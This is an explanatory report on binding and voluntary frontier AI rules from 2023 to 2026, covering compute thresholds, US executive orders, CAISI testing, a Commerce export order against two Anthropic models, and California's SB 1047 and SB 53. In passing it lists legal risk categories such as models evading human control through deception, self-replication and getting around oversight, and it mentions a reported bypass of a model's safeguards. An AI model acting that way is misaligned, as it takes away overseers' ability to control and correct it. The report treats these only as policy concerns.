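# Binding and voluntary rules for frontier AI in 2024 and 2025

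## What makes a frontier AI rule binding?

Frontier AI rules govern how companies develop and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include statutes, executive orders, company pledges to governments, and companies' own safety policies. Few have the force of law. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most risk-management initiatives remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements.

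A rule is binding if the law sets a duty and an authority or court can enforce it with a penalty or an order. A document's title is a poor guide to whether its rules are binding. Some statutes set no penalty for companies, and companies can now be penalized for breaking some of their own policies. A US executive order imposed duties on frontier developers for about fifteen months before a new president revoked it.

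### Frontier models and the companies that build them

There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) distinguishes two that governments use. The first is relative to other models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies and governments described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The second is based on the amount of computation used to train the model.

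According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's 2025 frontier AI law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The statute defines a "foundation model" as one that its developer trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and made adaptable to many distinct tasks. The European Union's AI Act instead uses the category "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission associates systemic risk with the most advanced models at any given time, or others of equivalent impact, but the Act also presumes it for any model trained using more than 10^25 operations.

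The two approaches cover increasingly different sets of models as the technology advances. Under a relative definition, a model that led the field in 2024 stops qualifying once enough rivals overtake it. Under a fixed threshold, that model still qualifies, and more models qualify every year until someone changes the threshold.

Few companies train models of this size. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that only a few could carry out a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year. The American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Alibaba in China, and cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that placed the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the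 strongest closed American ones.

### What training compute measures

Developers train a model by running it over large amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. This is different from a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second.

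Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. In a week it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a developer would need about 530,000 of these chips for a week, or about 10,000 for a year, to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The European threshold requires a tenth as many. Real training runs need more chips, because chips rarely sustain their top speed. Heim and Koessler also estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the tenfold gap between the two thresholds equals roughly twenty months of growth.

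Lawmakers favour training compute as a measure largely because a developer can estimate it while still budgeting for the training run. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group whose advice shaped SB 53, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that places heavier duties on whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. The quantity might be a property of the developer, such as its number of employees, or it might be the cost of building the model, the model's performance on tests, or its impact, such as its number of users. Test results are available only once the model exists, and user numbers only after release, by which time it is too late to impose a duty about how the company trains the model.

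Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. In 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds as the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. Compute tracks capability too, though less exactly. Heim and Koessler point to "scaling laws", the observed tendency of a model's prediction errors to fall as training compute rises. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and so can do more damage if they fail or someone misuses them.

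Training compute is an imprecise measure of a model's risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations at all, or on a system's actual risks. Heim and Koessler concede that some models with high training compute pose little danger, that some with low compute may pose a great deal, and that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute a given capability requires. They would therefore use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and then use tests of each model to decide which safeguards it needs.

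That seems the right use of a crude measure, provided that someone can correct it. *Article 51*, the EU's classification rule, allows the European Commission to designate a model that falls below the threshold, and requires it to amend the threshold when technical change makes this necessary. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

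Deciding which computation to count has become harder since 2024. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually amounted to around 1 per cent of it. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, which makes the wider count more suitable now. Some of those gains come from inference, the computation used when a model is run. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds do not count inference at all, and suggests that a capability needing 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the model reasons at greater length or generates many attempts at an answer.

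Verification is another problem. Cloud companies could in principle confirm how much computation a customer used, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical mechanism for checking the figures that developers report. *The California Report* warns, based on earlier AI policy in New York, that many companies may conclude that a rule does not cover them if they alone decide whether it does.

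### Five questions to put to any rule

Binding rules differ from voluntary commitments in whom they cover, what they require, who checks compliance, what penalty a breach carries, and whether they are in force. Both differ on these points from a hybrid that has become central to American state law, in which companies write their own rules and a statute enforces them.

The EU AI Act is binding. Since August 2025, it has required providers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations to evaluate those models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. The European Commission checks compliance and can impose fines.

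The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 developers signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are voluntary. Each developer promised to publish a safety framework, a written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. No authority has the legal power to check whether developers keep this promise, and breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own. A company that breaks it risks damage to its reputation and perhaps stricter legislation later.

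California's SB 53 combines binding and voluntary rules. A "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million including its affiliates, must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The company chooses most of the framework's substance, but if it doesn't comply, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the statute as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into accountability that the public can evaluate and the state can enforce. The company may still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

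The same questions help when a document's form is misleading. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute, but Prabhakar and colleagues note that it relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, and has no penalties for private companies. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a signatory can use it to show that it meets binding duties under the AI Act. Voluntary guidance may explain a practice in more detail than legislation does, as Prabhakar and colleagues observe, but still create no penalty for a company that ignores it.

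A bill imposes no obligations until it becomes law, which is easy to overlook when it receives as much attention as a law. One example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives that would cover only developers training models above 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). It was waiting for a committee hearing in September 2026 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), and by 1 December one of its two authors was rewriting it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

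### Disclosure, safety standards and prior approval

Binding rules also differ in what they require of a company. SB 53 mostly imposes duties to disclose, which require a developer to give information to the public or a regulator. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A developer may publish its report on a new model on the day of release.

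A safety standard sets a level of conduct or performance that a company must meet. *The California Report* cites the American limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million in any accessible part. A laboratory can measure the lead, and a toy above the limit fails even if its maker has disclosed the amount. The EU AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk is also a standard, but it is far less exact because there is no agreed unit for measuring the risk a model poses. Companies' own frameworks have the same difficulty. Bengio and colleagues note that these frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

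Under prior approval, a developer needs an authority's permission before it can proceed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would require this approval before training begins, and only developers that submit to oversight would be allowed to train potentially risky systems. In May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the US administration was reportedly considering requiring government clearance before the release of certain frontier models. A senior White House adviser compared the requirement to the Food and Drug Administration's review process. At the time, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested models only by voluntary agreement with their developers.

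In November 2026, a group of American business leaders proposed giving the government the power to halt deployment. This power is weaker than a requirement for prior approval, because developers can release a model unless the government acts first to stop them.

The argument for starting with disclosure is that regulators do not yet know enough to write good standards. Brookings makes this argument for California's approach, presenting it as a way to build evidence for later regulation without halting the development of a valuable technology. *The California Report* supports transparency too, but as a means to accountability that often needs outside verification to work. It also records the fear of "transparency washing", in which companies publish information instead of making substantive changes. A duty to disclose does not stop a company from accurately reporting a serious risk and releasing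 the model anyway. Doing so might breach a safety standard, and under prior approval the company could not make that decision itself. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Instrument | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Repealed, January 2025 |
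| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | Voluntary |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | In force; general-purpose model duties apply from August 2025 |
| September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Vetoed |
| December 2024 | Safety pledges by 17 Chinese AI companies | Voluntary |
| January 2025 | US Executive Order 14179 | In force |
| February 2025 | G7 Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework | Voluntary |
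| May 2025 | Japan's AI Promotion Act | In force |
| July 2025 | Proposed ten-year US moratorium on state AI laws | Not enacted; Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary |
| September 2025 | China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Voluntary |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | In force from 1 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | US Executive Order 14365 | In force |
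| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | South Korea's AI Framework Act | In force |
| By May 2026 | CAISI testing agreements with developers | Voluntary |
| July 2026 | EU Digital Omnibus on AI | In force |
| July 2026 | US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending |
| By September 2026 | Illinois's frontier safety law | Enacted |

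## What has the US federal government required of frontier developers?

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI statute as of August 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. Presidents and agencies have made federal policy on frontier models, mostly through executive orders, which a later president can revoke. An October 2023 order told the Commerce Department to require developers to report to the government. That order lasted until January 2025, and federal policy has since relied mainly on voluntary testing. The main exception came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models and Anthropic took both offline worldwide.

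### The reporting duty of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order imposed duties on private companies under the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. The rationale was that the government could require information from companies building AI because it had to verify that safe and reliable AI would remain available for defence and critical infrastructure. Critics could point out that the order had much wider aims, as the Mercatus Center notes that concerns about discrimination and job losses had also driven it.

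The White House's order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The companies had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs from attack. They also had to report who held the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how they secured the weights.

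The third subject was the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous capabilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities or replicate itself.

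The order defined a dual-use foundation model partly as one that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards to stop users from reaching these capabilities.

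The order used training compute to decide who had to report, until Commerce could define other technical conditions. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data.

Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. That is the combined top speed of about 320,000 A100 chips. At that speed, the cluster would pass 10^26 operations in less than twelve days.

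The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The authority for these rules came from a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

All of these were duties to disclose information to the government, not to the public. The reporting provisions set no limit on acceptable risk, required no approval before release, and did not require the government to publish what it received. There is no detailed public account of what developers reported.

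In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have amended the bureau's existing regulations on surveys of American industry. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models but raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits a second. Companies above the thresholds would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and the bureau would have followed up with further questions, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The reports would have covered development work, cybersecurity measures and red-team results, according to WorldECR's *Commerce proposes new rules to monitor advanced AI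 capabilities* (2024).

### What ended in 2025

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty ended with it because Congress had never written it into law. The quarterly survey was still only a proposal. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* had identified the order as one of the survey's two main legal foundations.

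The voluntary parts of federal policy lasted longer. NIST still maintains its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that companies may choose to follow, and government scientists continued to test models by agreement with developers. California's SB 53 now uses the revoked order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

The Biden administration issued a second measure in January 2025, the Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, which capped exports of advanced chips to particular countries and would have created an export category for model weights. American export regulations assign controlled goods and technologies to numbered categories, which help determine when an exporter needs a licence. A category for weights would have given Commerce a standing basis for controlling their transfer abroad. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, arguing that the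 rule had "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

The replacement policy placed no comparable duty on developers. Executive Order 14179, also from January 2025, directed officials to write a plan for American leadership in AI and for removing barriers to its development. Prabhakar and colleagues count more than 90 actions in the resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025, covering innovation, infrastructure, the government's own use of AI and international policy. These actions are tasks for the government, so a developer cannot breach them.

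### Testing by agreement

Biden's administration had also set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to evaluate advanced models. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name fits a shift in federal policy emphasis that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes, from safety (such as aligning AI with human values) towards security (such as protecting AI from cyberattack).

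CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with their developers. Under the earliest agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models before and after public release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to an HPCwire report that PixelMind AI reposted, evaluators may test for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and may work in classified settings.

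Developers often give evaluators versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. When an ordinary version refuses a dangerous request, evaluators learn only that the safeguard worked that time. Testing these versions helps them measure what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

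No federal law requires a developer to give CAISI a model, so a developer may decline to sign a testing agreement. Signing gives CAISI access to the model but no authority to block its release. The Congressional Research Service says that some frontier companies had no agreement, and that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how thorough the testing is.

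### The cybersecurity framework of 2026

By spring 2026 the administration was considering a larger government role before models are released. It had an executive order ready but withdrew it on May 21. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to Trump's reported concern that the order would hinder American companies competing with Chinese ones. The draft would have asked developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 90 days. Some people in industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

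Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model early for defence.

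The order does not require developers to take part, or to change a model if the evaluators find a problem. Its section on frontier models states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, concludes that the order formally imposes no obligations on AI developers, though the firm reads the order as recognizing that some government involvement in releases may be necessary.

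Biden's order selected models by training compute, while Trump's selects them by measured capability. Capability is closer to the risk itself, but evaluators can test it only once a model exists. The 2026 benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had weak hacking skills would fall outside the framework. Federal testers would see that model before release only if its developer had agreed to provide it some other way, such as through CAISI.

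The Congressional Research Service says further gaps could arise if major developers decline to participate, officials define covered models narrowly, or the review is too short to reveal the risks. It adds that participation may bring a company closer cooperation with security agencies, but that the company might hesitate because it may also face probing questions about its model's architecture and training data. Federal systems that hold such details could also become targets for attack.

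Officials had the AI model evaluation framework ready in early August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House reviewed it on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others and had no plans to publish it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) called it one of the administration's most substantial efforts to establish a formal review of frontier models. While the framework remains secret, the public cannot tell how the government decides which models are covered or what happens when a test goes badly.

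Other federal measures of 2026 did not fill the gap. A national policy framework published in March made recommendations to Congress, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September, told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It imposes no obligations on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed the same day, is voluntary. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, targets state AI laws.

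Several bills in Congress would create duties for developers. They include the FRONTIER Act and the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, wrote in November 2026 that bipartisan proposals for independent audits, incident reporting and powers to shut down dangerous systems had not yet become law.

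### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic alone. The company needed a licence before any foreign national could use either of its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

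The department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. According to the Miami Herald, the letter to Anthropic threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance. The order was therefore binding, though it applied to one developer and two models. Its breadth still surprised specialists, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export control law unprecedented.

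According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. It also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release. If so, cooperating with voluntary testing did not protect the company from an abrupt order. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said it should do so through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

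It is doubtful that Commerce had the power to issue the order. Export regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether answering a prompt is a "release". Fable's users send and receive text but never see the model's weights or source code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. Also, one provision Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the letter covered foreign nationals of every country.

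The essay considers an objection based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own system on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access begins to resemble transferring technology. In response, the essay compares models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, but the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreign national in the United States as an export. The software comparison seems the stronger argument, although a lawsuit filed on 23 June put the question before a federal court. Commerce might have had a more direct route through the export category for model weights, but the same administration had withdrawn it a year earlier.

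In late June, Commerce relaxed the order to let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, but left the limits on Fable 5 unchanged (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

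The episode makes it harder to treat federal testing as purely voluntary. Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today July 3 2026* (2026), a blog summary of Anthropic's announcement, lists the company's new commitments, including a promise to give the government early access to future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Anthropic made that promise as it was getting its products back. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and Axios reported that OpenAI complained the government's reviews were not sustainable. A developer may still legally decline testing, but it now has reason to worry about how the government might respond.

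### General powers that still apply

Export control is still the government's strongest general power over frontier developers. The withdrawal of the June letter did not settle what Commerce may do, and the department could send another. Its authority is clearer when a company hands over model weights, which is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Controls on chips also affect who can train a frontier model. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. The rule sets no safety duties for American developers.

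Consumer protection law applies to AI companies as to other businesses. The Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating several AI developers in 2026, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a developer that misleads customers about its safeguards risks enforcement. This power does not require developers to test their models or report the results.

Federal criminal law covers computer intrusion and fraud whether or not the offender uses AI. Executive Order 14409 creates no new offence, but it directs the Attorney General to give priority to cases in which someone uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

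The government can also set conditions for the products it buys. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The administration has also sought to keep what it calls "woke" AI out of federal agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. These conditions can influence developers that want federal contracts, but companies that don't sell to the government can ignore them.

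## What do state laws in California, New York and Illinois require?

Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, so the standing legal duties on American developers come mainly from the states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. California and New York require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Neither state sets a maximum level of risk for a model. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have set one, but the governor vetoed it.

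### SB 1047 and the duty of reasonable care

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 passed both houses in late August 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on additional data), if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

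The central duty was to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime.

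Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, which compares what someone did with what a careful person would have done. The bill listed considerations for applying this standard to AI, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

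Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training run and every copy and derivative of the model under the developer's control, but not copies that others controlled, such as those made from weights the developer had released. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had met them.

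Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. It had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The law also set an inexact safety standard by prohibiting the developer from using or releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer did not need the state's permission, but the attorney general could sue if the developer judged the risk badly.

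SB 1047 would also have required each developer, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted records and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the compute thresholds. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines those customers were using.

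The largest penalties applied to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and an injunction, a court order that might have stopped a release.

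### Why Newsom vetoed it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

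Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047's coverage looks weaker in hindsight. A law that misses dangerous small models can be extended to them, and the gap is not a reason to leave the largest models unregulated. A year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and is even more focused on size because it adds a revenue test for its main duties. His complaint about strict standards applies less to SB 53, which requires developers to provide documents and reports, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases.

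### The California Report

In September 2024, Newsom asked three scholars to help California develop an approach to generative AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their group released a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. The report took no position on any particular bill.

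The group argued that policymakers should use modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, as well as records of past harm. For example, people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. This argument weakened the case for postponing rules until AI had caused a disaster. The group also reported that evidence of risk had grown since the veto. It cited a finding that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. Several developers had warned that their models were close to being able to help novices make biological weapons or significantly assist cyberattacks.

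Its historical cases supported a principle of "trust but verify". The tobacco industry had drowned out independent research linking smoking to cancer, and weaker federal regulation had preempted stronger state efforts to protect consumers. Energy companies' own documents had recorded the risks of climate change, but independent assessment could have given policymakers better evidence to act on. The group argued that companies often hold the best information about their products' dangers, and that governments should draw on this expertise while having someone else check it. It did not claim that AI companies had the same motives as the tobacco and energy companies.

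Wiener's SB 53 was meant to implement the group's recommendations, according to a September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill adopted the group's proposal for an incident reporting system that combines mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from the public. It also followed the group's advice on whistleblowers. Existing laws often protected employees who reported illegal acts, but a company could release a dangerous model against its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger even if no law has been broken, and it prohibits large developers from breaking their own safety policies.

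The bill departed from the group's advice on which companies to cover. The group had warned against thresholds based on a company's characteristics, because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as China's DeepSeek had shown. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this warning when they opposed the bill's revenue test. The legislature kept the test to avoid burdening smaller companies, but conceded in the bill's findings that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

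### Whom SB 53 covers, and for which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets two tiers of obligations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A large frontier developer also met the $500 million revenue threshold in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic information about new models, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also write a safety framework.

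A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
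- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The law therefore does not cover many of the harms most often associated with AI, such as discrimination, job losses and election disinformation, unless they are part of one of these catastrophes.

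### The framework a company must write and follow

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting and assessing thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
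4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing itself so that staff carry out these processes;
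10. managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The statute does not specify what capability threshold is too high, which tests a developer must run or how well a safeguard must work. For example, a company must describe its approach to third-party assessment, but under the statute it does not have to hire an assessor for a given model.

The company must then follow the framework it wrote. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to get outside testing for biological risks before every release. If it skips the test to meet a launch date, the attorney general can sue, even though no statute requires the test. A competitor that promises outside testing only "where appropriate" could skip the same test with much less legal risk.

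This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. SB 1047 required protocols detailed enough for an outsider to check, but SB 53 does not. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and gives it 30 days to publish and justify a material change. The developer could therefore relax a promise before releasing a model and explain the change afterwards.

Anthropic, which supported the bill, made the opposite argument about incentives. It told the legislature that without SB 53, companies with increasingly powerful models might reduce their own safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A legal duty to publish and follow a framework stops a company from quietly abandoning the practice. It does less to stop companies from gradually weakening what they promise, although publication allows outsiders to notice.

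### What developers must disclose about released and internal models

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Most of the basic report has little to do with catastrophic risk. It contains the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

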